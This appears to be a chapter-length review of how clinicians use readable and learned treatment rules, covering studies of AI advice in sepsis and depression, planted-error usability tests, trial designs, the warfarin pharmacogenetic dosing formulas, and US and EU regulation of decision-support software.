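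People can do well on one of these and badly on the next. A nurse may like a rule because it is short, without noticing what it does between 250 and 350. A doctor may predict the rule's advice perfectly and still accept a recommendation the software based on another patient's blood test. A clinician who spots every error gains nothing from the rule if they would have made the same choices without it.

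### A survey of ten practitioners

Tschernutter and colleagues showed clinicians a complete learned rule, which few researchers have done. They had learned the rule, a set of five boxes, from the ACTG 175 trial. A patient who fits any of the boxes receives zidovudine plus zalcitabine, and everyone else receives zidovudine alone. The researchers sent the rule, along with a linear score and a decision tree, to 10 practitioners in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, mostly doctors but including two pharmacists.

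The practitioners rated each form from 0 ("black box") to 10 ("fully transparent"). Nine of the ten rated the boxes above the neutral 5, and nine said they would consider using such recommendations. The three forms scored about equally, with a slight preference for trees. The questionnaire may have encouraged favorable answers, because it introduced the boxes as the researchers' own new system and described the other two forms as lacking theoretical guarantees.

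All four questions were about opinions, so nobody had to apply the rule to a patient. The rule gives odd results for some patients. Consider a 30-year-old who weighs 70 kg, has a CD8 count of 800 and scores 100 on the Karnofsky scale, which rates how well a patient manages daily life. With a CD4 count of 400, this patient fits the first box and gets both drugs. At 430, the patient falls into a gap between boxes and gets zidovudine alone. At 460, the patient fits the third box and gets both drugs again. There is no obvious medical reason for this, and the gap is probably an accident of which patients were in the trial.

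Any of the ten respondents could have found the gap by working on paper, but the survey can't show whether they did, whether they would have noticed a wrong recommendation, or whether they would have prescribed better with the rule than without it. Nine said they would consider using the rule, even though the questionnaire gave no figures on patient outcomes.

### Treatment advice with and without explanations

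In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested what clinicians do with bad advice. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for 17 invented patients. Five cases came without advice. The other 12 came with recommendations labelled as the output of a machine-learning model. The researchers had written these themselves and deliberately made a third of them wrong.

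Some recommendations came with no explanation. The others came with one of three kinds: a placebo sentence, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes; a list of four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the recommendation; or prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Five specialists had already scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 or 1 (best).

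| Advice shown | Average score of the drug chosen (0 to 1) | Confidence in the choice (1 to 5) | Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 | |
| Correct, all kinds of explanation | 0.384 | 3.65 | 3.52 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 | 3.60 | 3.38 |
| Wrong, placebo | 0.311 | 3.65 | 3.36 |
| Wrong, list of facts | 0.262 | 3.67 | 3.48 |
| Wrong, rules of thumb | 0.327 | 3.57 | 3.36 |

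Clinicians made the worst choices when they received wrong advice along with the list of facts. Yet they were exactly as confident in those choices as in the ones they made alone, and they rated the wrong advice almost as useful as correct advice.

The evidence that the list of facts made wrong advice more dangerous is weak. Clinicians scored 0.262 when wrong advice came with the list, significantly lower than without advice, but Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between that score and the 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice.

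The advice also failed to improve the clinicians' average score, which was 0.356 with or without it. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.667. The clinicians had some reason for caution, because the researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model, so they could not learn which to trust. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning followed the advice 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar. The more familiar clinicians nevertheless tended to rate the advice as more useful.

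#### Sepsis, where nobody knows the right dose

Two experiments used the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. The doctors saw the case alone, or with the doses other doctors had given, the system's doses, or the system's doses and a ranking of the measurements behind them.

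When doctors saw the system's doses, their fluid prescriptions shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed unaided. The shift was 85 ml an hour when they also saw an explanation in the form of a ranking of measurements. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the ranking. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than other doctors, so Nagendran and colleagues doubted that such ratings are a valid way to assess explanations. Some doctors commented that the top-ranked measurements made no physiological sense.

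In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) listened to 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud about four patients each. They chose moments when the system's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated one patient without advice, one with a plain recommendation, one with a chart of the five most influential measurements, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

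Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with plain text. They agreed with the advice in about 42% of decisions (10 of 24) with either form. Without advice, they made the same choice as the system in 33% of cases (8 of 24). These numbers are small, and everyone saw the forms in the same order, so part of the rise in ratings may have come from clinicians getting used to the system.

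The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each. The chart showed why a patient was placed in a group, but not why the treatment suited that group. One clinician asked why low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, found no answer in the chart and went against the advice.

Half of the clinicians followed only part of a recommendation, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. One would have started the fluids and added the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. That may be sensible care, but nobody has evaluated it. Estimates from patient records assume that doctors follow the rule in full, so a committee should not apply them to patients who get only part of the recommended treatment.

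The two sepsis experiments show how much the advice changed clinicians' decisions, but not whether it improved them, because neither experiment had an agreed right answer.

### Whether newer studies agree

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setting in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. In a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. Four of the six AI recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

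Doctors did much better here than with the antidepressants, probably because an extreme dose is easier to recognise than a second-rate drug. The explanations seem to have helped little. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more often at the explanations beside the unsafe ones than at those beside the safe ones. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so their effect on the doctors' decisions is unknown.

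*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a reassuring display can do harm. In the study, 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with advice from a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the advice was right, they adopted the advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the physician was right and the advice was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one. Cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

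However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a clinician study that varied whether the advice was correct. Explanations improved clinicians' overall performance in accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

The newer work therefore supports the earlier warning against relying on ratings, but it does not show that explanations fail in general. Their effect seems to depend on what they contain and how obvious the errors are.

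#### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave clinicians a fully readable rule and then tested how they used it. The advice came from opaque models, or from researchers imitating one, and was shown with an explanation. The rules of thumb in the antidepressant study were readable, but the recommendations shown beside them came from elsewhere. The survey of ten practitioners used a readable rule but collected only opinions.

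Clinicians might do better with a readable rule because they can recalculate its advice and catch a software error, which they can't do with a list of influential facts. They might also do worse if the rule's clarity reassures them, as the citations seem to have done.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) tested whether people could use a readable version of a program that plays Atari games to predict its next move, then measured trust in a separate task. One of the paper's decision trees begins by checking whether "Feature 12" is at most 14,173.283. People can follow that branch and name the right move, but they can't tell whether the move makes sense, because Feature 12 is a number that a neural network extracted from the screen. Clinicians need to know what each input means before they can spot an error in a rule.

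### A one-page explanation

A clinician who has to use a rule needs a page that gives its purpose, its inputs, the rule in words, an example patient on each side of a threshold, the situations in which nobody has tested it, and the reasons to override it. The table gives the text of such a page for the SMART rule, as a clinic might have received it when the trial began in 2002.

| Part | Text for the clinic |
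|---|---|
| Purpose | To reduce side effects by giving HIV drugs only when the CD4 count is low. |
| Inputs | The latest CD4 count per microlitre, and whether the patient is taking the drugs now. The rule does not use the viral load. |
| The rule in words | If the patient is off the drugs, keep them off until the count falls below 250, then restart. If the patient is on the drugs, continue until the count rises above 350 and a second test confirms it, then stop. |
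| Two patients | Ana and Ben are both off the drugs. Ana's count is 245, so she restarts. Ben's is 255, so he stays off. |
| Not tested | No large trial has yet compared illness and deaths under this rule with those on continuous treatment. This trial admits only people with a count above 350, so it will not show whether the rule suits people who start lower. |
| When to override | Restart the drugs at any count if symptoms such as oral thrush appear. If a count does not fit the patient's history, repeat the test before acting on it. Record the reason for every override. |

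The last two instructions are ordinary good practice and not part of the rule itself.

Ana and Ben illustrate the threshold. Their counts are so close that the difference could be ordinary fluctuation, so a doctor may ask whether they need different care. Because this rule also depends on current treatment, a second pair of patients would be useful. If both have a count of 300, the rule continues treatment for the one already taking the drugs but doesn't start it for the other. A reader who expects a single cut-off will predict the wrong treatment for one of them.

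The page should state what nobody has tested, because clinicians may otherwise assume that the rule has been fully tested and works well. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study of how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions, did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the system. Its discussion suggests that they probably believed the system was validated and free of errors.

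A page explaining the SMART rule to clinicians today would open with the trial's results and a warning not to use the rule. A similar page could not explain the learned HIV formula, because nobody could find two patients on either side of the point where the treatment changes without running the simulator.

### A test with planted errors

None of the experiments above tested a page like this one, so a hospital should test it on its own staff before relying on it. A set of short invented cases, called vignettes, is enough for this test.

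1. Give half of the clinicians the full page and the other half only the rule in words. Comparing the two groups shows whether the rest of the page helps.
2. Show about ten cases without advice and ask what the rule would recommend. Include counts just above and below each threshold, and counts of 300 for patients on and off the drugs.
3. Show about 20 new cases. For each, ask what the clinician would prescribe, then reveal the software's advice and ask whether they accept it. Some of the advice should be wrong.
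4. Ask for ratings of clarity and trust separately, and don't use them as a substitute for the other scores.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, makes a similar distinction. Participants accept or reject the advice in 21 cases and also rate their trust in it, so the researchers can check whether the ratings match the decisions.

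Asking clinicians for a decision before showing them the advice matters because they may find the cases hard even without it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 228 physicians in which those working without advice chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. Without that baseline, someone could wrongly conclude from a score of 50% with advice that the advice did harm.

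#### Choosing the errors

The planted errors should be of different kinds, because they test different knowledge.

- The advice breaks the rule. A patient off the drugs has a count of 240, and the software says to stay off them. Anyone who has learned the rule can catch this.
- The advice follows the rule but ignores a reason to override it. A patient off the drugs has a count of 400 and oral thrush, and the software says to stay off them.
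- The advice follows the rule but uses a bad input. The patient's count was 620 last month and is 62 today, with no change in health, and the software says to restart the drugs. The clinician should suspect a typing mistake and repeat the test.

Clinicians should agree on which advice is wrong before a hospital uses it in a test. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that, before the simulated-ward experiment, other doctors tried the six cases and agreed with 93% of the labels marking advice as safe or unsafe. If the pilot group is split on a case, the hospital should drop or rewrite it.

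Experts can agree and still be wrong, as the SMART thresholds showed. The test measures whether staff can use a rule as its designers intended, but it does not establish whether they should use that rule.

#### Scoring acceptance and rejection separately

Suppose three doctors each see 20 recommendations, of which 14 are correct and six are wrong.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right overall |
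|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adler | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Dr Bose | 8 of 14 (57%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Dr Chen | 12 of 14 (86%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

Dr Adler and Dr Bose have the same overall score for different reasons. Dr Adler accepts everything, so any fault in the software reaches the patient, whereas Dr Bose catches every fault but also rejects almost half of the good advice. The overall score also depends on how many errors the hospital plants. If it planted one error in 20 instead of six, Dr Adler would score 95% by still accepting everything.

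Both rates also matter on the ward, where errors should be much rarer than in a test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in Festor and colleagues' simulation. They would stop about 42 of the unsafe recommendations and about 276 of the safe ones, so 87% of the recommendations they stopped would have been safe. Some of those refusals might reflect reasonable disagreement about the dose. Even so, the rule would affect care much less than its designers expected.

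Six errors are too few to judge one person. A doctor who tossed a coin would do at least as well as Dr Chen, rejecting five or more of the six, about one time in nine. Twenty clinicians make 120 decisions about wrong advice, enough to show whether the group misses a particular kind of error.

Clinicians' mistakes suggest what to change. If they cannot predict the advice, the rule needs clearer wording or better examples. If they predict it well but miss a mistyped count, rewriting the rule is unlikely to help, and the software should display the last few counts with their dates beside each recommendation. If they overlook a patient's thrush, the software could ask about symptoms before it gives any advice.

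## Trials, approval and monitoring

A rule can pass every check on paper, and staff can understand it fully, before it guides any patient's care. A hospital can introduce it in steps that put few people at risk early on. The hospital should write down beforehand what would end each step, because a team that has spent a year working on a rule will be reluctant to give it up.

### Silent running and a supervised pilot

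In a silent run, software calculates the rule's recommendation for every eligible patient, but nobody treating those patients sees it. The hospital measures how often an input is missing, how long each recommendation takes to appear and how often it differs from the doctor's choice. Clinicians who did not treat the patients review a sample of the disagreements. The hospital also compares how often the rule recommends each treatment with how often it did so in the developers' data. A large difference may mean that the hospital's patients differ from those in the developers' data, or that someone has entered CD4 counts in the wrong unit.

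The process should stop if the software often fails to produce a recommendation, if it recommends drugs that patients cannot safely take, or if the reviewers judge too many of the disagreements unsafe. The HIV formula would fail immediately because it needs the number of infected cells, which no clinic could supply. Even a perfect silent run is no evidence that the software helps patients, because their outcomes still result from their doctors' choices.

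In a supervised pilot, a few trained clinicians see the rule's recommendations for perhaps 50 patients, and a senior doctor confirms each one before anyone acts on it. The hospital records which recommendations the clinicians accept, change or reject, and why. It also records any treatment delays, side effects and near misses. If the rule may have caused serious harm, the pilot should pause until people outside the team have reviewed what happened. Frequent overrides are also a reason to stop, because a trial would reveal little about the rule if clinicians ignored its advice.

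A pilot of this size cannot establish safety. If none of 50 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 6% (3 divided by the number of patients gives a rough upper 95% limit). The SMART rule caused about two extra illnesses or deaths per 100 patients a year, so a 50-patient pilot could easily have missed this harm.

### Whom to randomise

A randomised trial measures whether patients do better under the rule, ideally by counting deaths, illness and side effects. An independent board should review the results as they accumulate and be able to stop the trial if patients are being harmed, as happened in the SMART trial. Investigators can assign the rule at random to patients, clinicians or whole hospitals.

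| Unit | When it suits the rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Clinicians can treat neighbouring patients differently, as with a drug dose | Clinicians may learn the rule and use it for the comparison group |
| Clinicians | Each patient has one main clinician, who could not easily forget the rule | Clinicians differ in skill and in the patients they see |
| Hospitals or wards | A whole team carries out the rule, or it changes a shared protocol | The trial needs many more patients |

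Readable rules make the drawback in the first row worse because doctors can memorise them, unlike a forest of decision trees. An intensive care doctor can remember a threshold for starting vasopressin after seeing it twice. This is a good reason to randomise hospitals when testing a short rule, as the VASSPR trial of vasopressin thresholds did.

Randomising hospitals requires more patients than randomising individual patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Investigators therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many patients.

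Trials of treatment rules also lose precision because the rule and the doctor often agree. Suppose 30% of patients die under usual care. If the rule changes treatment for one patient in five and lowers mortality among those patients by five percentage points, overall mortality falls by one point, and a trial would need about 67,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the investigators ran the rule first and randomised only the patients for whom it disagreed with the doctor, they would need about 2,700, although they would have to screen five times that number. This design works best for a single decision, because later disagreements are hard to foresee.

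### Trials with several decision points

In a sequentially randomised trial, investigators randomise the same patients again at later decisions. For example, they might randomly assign half of 400 people with depression to start with medication and half to start with talking therapy. After eight weeks, those who have improved continue their treatment, and the investigators randomise the rest to switch to the other treatment or add it. The trial then contains four complete rules, one of which is "start with medication, and add therapy if it has not worked".

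Investigators have to weight the patients to estimate the value of that rule. Suppose that 200 people start medication and 100 of them improve, and that 80 of those 100 are well after six months. Investigators assign 50 of the other 100 to add therapy, and 20 of those 50 are well at six months. Pooling these patients gives 100 well out of 150, or 67%. This is too high, because it leaves out half of the people who did not improve. Each of the 50 must count twice to represent the missing patients, which gives 120 well out of 200, or 60%.

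These are the same importance weights that developers use with hospital records, but here the investigators set the probabilities themselves, so no unrecorded factor could have influenced which treatment a patient received. The design can also show that the best first treatment depends on what follows it. For example, medication might help fewer people than therapy in the first eight weeks but still be the better first treatment if adding therapy to it works especially well.

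A sequentially randomised trial suits treatment rules with two or three decisions. The HIV formula involves 300 decisions with four options each, so almost no patient's randomly assigned treatments would match a given rule throughout. For such a rule, investigators would have to compare the whole rule with usual care. They should do the same for a rule learned from a sequentially randomised trial, because the best of several estimates tends to be partly due to chance.

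### Warfarin: a learned formula that reached trials

People chose the thresholds in SMART and VASSPR, so neither trial tested a learned rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues learned their vasopressin rule from data, but it was opaque and they evaluated it only on past records. The formulas for dosing warfarin are learned and readable, and several randomised trials have tested them.

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot and too much can cause dangerous bleeding, yet the right dose varies several-fold between people. Doctors adjust it using the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, which should be between 2 and 3 for most patients. Two genes explain part of the variation in dose. *VKORC1* encodes the enzyme that warfarin blocks, and *CYP2C9* encodes an enzyme that breaks warfarin down.

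In 2009 the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium published this formula:

√(weekly dose in mg) = 5.6044 − 0.2614 × age in decades + 0.0087 × height in cm + 0.0128 × weight in kg − genetic terms + terms for race and interacting drugs

The consortium fitted its warfarin dosing formula by linear regression to 4,043 patients whose doctors had already found a stable dose by trial and error, then tested it on 1,009 others. More complicated methods, such as regression trees, predicted the dose no better. Warfarin is an unusually easy case for learning because each patient's INR eventually shows which dose was right, whereas nothing comparable shows whether a patient with HIV should have stayed on treatment.

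For a white patient aged 70 who is 170 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and takes no interacting drugs, the formula gives these doses.

| Genetic result | Square root | Weekly dose |
|---|---|---|
| No variants found | 6.28 | 39 mg |
| One copy of the *VKORC1* variant | 5.41 | 29 mg |
| Two copies of the *VKORC1* variant | 4.58 | 21 mg |
| Two copies, and one copy of *CYP2C9*\*3 | 3.64 | 13 mg |

According to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*, the two genes and clinical factors together account for nearly 60% of the variation in dose. This doesn't show whether starting with a predicted dose helps patients, since doctors will adjust the dose anyway.

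#### Two trials with different answers

Two trials published in 2013 measured the percentage of time that patients' INR stayed within the target range.

| | EU-PACT | COAG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 455 in Britain and Sweden, 98% white | 1,015 in the United States, 67% white |
| Dosing in the genetic group | Modified consortium formula | A similar formula by Gage and colleagues |
| Dosing in the comparison group | Fixed starting doses for three days | A formula using clinical facts only |
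| Period measured | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Difference in time in range | +7.1 percentage points (P < 0.001) | −0.2 points (P = 0.91) |

*Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that patients in EU-PACT spent 67.4% of the time in the therapeutic range with genetic dosing and 60.3% without it. The genetic group reached the range in 21 days on average, compared with 29 for the other group. But the genetic group's doses came from a formula that also adjusted for age and body size, while the comparison group got fixed doses, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of the genetic test from the benefit of using a formula.

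The COAG trial isolated the effect of genetic information. Its investigators explain in *Statistical design of personalized medicine interventions* that both groups received a starting dose from a formula, a revision after four or five days and then identical adjustments, and that only the use of genetic information differed. The trial was double-blind, so neither patients nor their clinicians knew which formula had set the dose. Compared with a formula that lacked it, the genetic information made no difference on average.

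*Pharmacogenetics-Based versus Conventional Dosing of Warfarin*, a meta-analysis of nine trials, also found that genetic dosing increased time in range by 5.6 percentage points compared with fixed doses (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.9), but showed no clear advantage over other ways of choosing a dose. A hospital that tests a learned rule only against the weakest alternative may pay for inputs it does not need.

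#### Black patients in COAG

The average of −0.2 combines opposite results in two groups of patients. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that genetic dosing reduced time in range by 8.3 percentage points (P = 0.01), or a little over two days in the four weeks, among Black patients, who made up 27% of those analysed. Among the other 700 patients, time in range rose by 2.8 points, which could have been due to chance (P = 0.15). Weighted by group size, the gain and the loss nearly cancel out.

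The probable cause is a gap in the genetic test. *Cardiovascular precision medicine* explains that the trials' formulas used the *CYP2C9* variants \*2 and \*3 but omitted others, including \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11, that matter in people of African ancestry. These variants also slow the breakdown of warfarin, so a person who carries \*8 but neither \*2 nor \*3 would appear to have no variant and receive too high a dose.

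For a Black patient of the same age and size as in the table, with no variant found, the consortium's formula predicts a dose of 36 mg a week. If that patient had an untested variant with the same effect as \*3, the right dose would be about 26 mg, so the prediction would be 40% too high.

Someone reading the genetic formula might have questioned its race term. It subtracts 0.28 from the square root of the dose for Black patients, while the consortium's formula without genes adds 0.41. Black patients carry the *VKORC1* variant less often, so it makes sense to expect a higher dose when there is no test result. Once the formula includes the result, the negative term probably compensates in part for unmeasured variants. But it gives every Black patient the same correction, which is too large for people without those variants and too small for people with them.

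Although such a formula lists the variants it uses, only someone who knows the genetics of warfarin in African populations would notice which ones are missing. Testing the formula on more patients like those used to develop it would not reveal the gap either. If a group makes up a small part of the data, a formula can predict its doses badly and still have a low average error. Developers need enough patients from each group to estimate its error separately, and inputs that capture why patients in that group differ.

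*Ethnic Diversity* suggests that the Black patients' results could explain why COAG found no overall benefit. They probably explain only part of the difference from EU-PACT, since even the non-Black patients gained just 2.8 points. The later GIFT trial, in patients having hip or knee replacements, also compared genetic dosing with a clinical formula. Only 6% of its patients were Black, and time in range rose by 3.4 points (P = 0.004). Genetic dosing therefore seems to add about three points over a clinical formula in mostly white populations, and much of EU-PACT's larger gain may have come from comparing it with a fixed dose instead. The size of the loss among Black patients in COAG is uncertain because there were only about 255 of them, but the loss is hard to dismiss because it has a known biological cause.

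The formulas have not become routine. *Being precise with anticoagulation* notes that cardiology and thoracic societies do not recommend genetic testing for everyone starting warfarin, although a pharmacogenetics group, CPIC, publishes advice on adjusting doses for patients whose variants are known.

### Monitoring after adoption

Once a hospital adopts a rule, it should keep tracking missing inputs, how often the rule makes each recommendation, overrides and outcomes, with separate results for groups such as those in COAG. One named person needs the authority to switch the rule off, and the hospital should agree in advance on what would trigger that. The hospital should do another silent run after any change to the formula, its units or the laboratory test behind an input.

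A hospital that monitors only outcomes can be slow to detect a harmful rule. If a rule raises mortality from 10% to 15%, the hospital would need results from about 315 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That takes under seven weeks with 200 patients a month, but 16 months with 20 a month. Tracking earlier signs can shorten the delay. With warfarin, for example, very high INR results would increase well before serious bleeding did.

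Monitoring also becomes harder when everyone follows the rule, because there is no longer a comparison group. If deaths fall, better nursing or milder illness could be responsible. A hospital group can introduce the rule at one site after another, in random order, and use the sites still waiting as the comparison.

A rule can also go out of date without any change to its formula. Better drugs and new trials made the CD4 threshold for starting HIV treatment outdated. The committee should set a date for reviewing each rule against current treatment, even if monitoring has found no problem.

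### What American regulators ask

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that guides treatment as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, but a hospital or supplier that departs from it still has to satisfy the law.

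1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

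A short formula partly meets the fourth condition, because it shows which inputs the software uses and how it combines them. The FDA also recommends that the supplier state the intended users and patients, explain in plain language how to obtain each input, and describe the data and results of validation studies, including groups in which performance is poor or untested. The software should also tell the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. Displaying √E′ / ln(T₁′) would provide almost none of this information, and most clinicians could not judge a forecast of cytotoxic T cells.

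One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases and disclosed its purpose and overall performance, but it fails the fourth condition because the clinician cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A formula would show the clinician which information was used and which variables influenced the recommendation, but not whether the data were independent.

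An opaque model might also meet the fourth condition, since the FDA accepts machine learning as a basis for recommendations if the supplier explains it well enough for the user. Even a readable rule cannot meet the condition if it is for a critical, time-sensitive decision. The FDA excludes these decisions because clinicians would not have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and because people in a hurry rely too heavily on automated advice. Software that applied a one-line threshold for vasopressin in septic shock would therefore probably remain a device.

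Software that uses a short formula can also fail the other conditions. A program that gives a single treatment may fail the third, although the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A prioritised list of options is acceptable, and software that uses an index formula could show one because the formula already scores every option. Software for a warfarin formula fails the first condition if it analyses a file of gene sequences, but a specific genetic result from an authorised test can count as ordinary medical information.

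The FDA does not review a rule as a device if it meets all four conditions, so exemption is not a sign of quality, and the hospital may be the first to ask for evidence that the rule works. The fourth condition also concerns what a clinician is able to review. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, explanations did not stop clinicians from following wrong advice. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, and a hospital could use planted errors to do this.

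### What European regulators ask

The European Union's AI Act applies only to software that fits its definition of an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The definition covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations. Whether a one-line formula does this is open to dispute. The law firm Orrick reports in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) that the guidelines exclude simple prediction systems and some uses of linear and logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression falls within the definition.

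The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* states that the guidelines are not binding. A supplier should therefore get legal advice before treating a short learned formula as exempt from the AI Act. Software outside the Act may still be a medical device, and European device law would then apply to it.

Under the AI Act, AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 then requires the supplier to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and input data and, where appropriate, its performance in specific groups. A readable formula helps users interpret the output, but the supplier of a warfarin formula would still have to disclose a result like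 the one in Black patients.

The EU AI Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (*Article 14*, in the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the habit of trusting automated advice, and override or stop the system. Article 26, on the same site, requires hospitals to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

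These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product law, including medical devices. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A hospital could therefore buy an older product in 2029 that has never had to meet the new requirements.

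The details may change again. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that suppliers need not meet the same requirement twice. By 2 September 2027 it must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. Organisations that use AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union softened this duty in 2026, so they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

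### Reporting standards

Three standards can help a committee read the evidence. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, whether the developers used regression or machine learning. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the quality of such studies and the risk that their results are biased. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early use with real patients, including errors, safety and how clinicians respond to the advice. It therefore fits the supervised pilot best.

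TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI concern prediction, but an accurate prediction can still lead to bad treatment, as the pneumonia model could have done for patients with asthma. A report on that model could meet every item on a prediction checklist without covering what would happen to those patients if they were sent home.

DECIDE-AI comes closer to treatment decisions, but it is a guide to reporting small early studies, which cannot show whether a rule improves outcomes. It was also written for decision-support systems in general, so a committee reviewing a learned treatment rule should also ask who chose the weights in the reward and which treatments and decision times the developers considered. The committee should also request the figures needed to check any benefit estimated from patient records.
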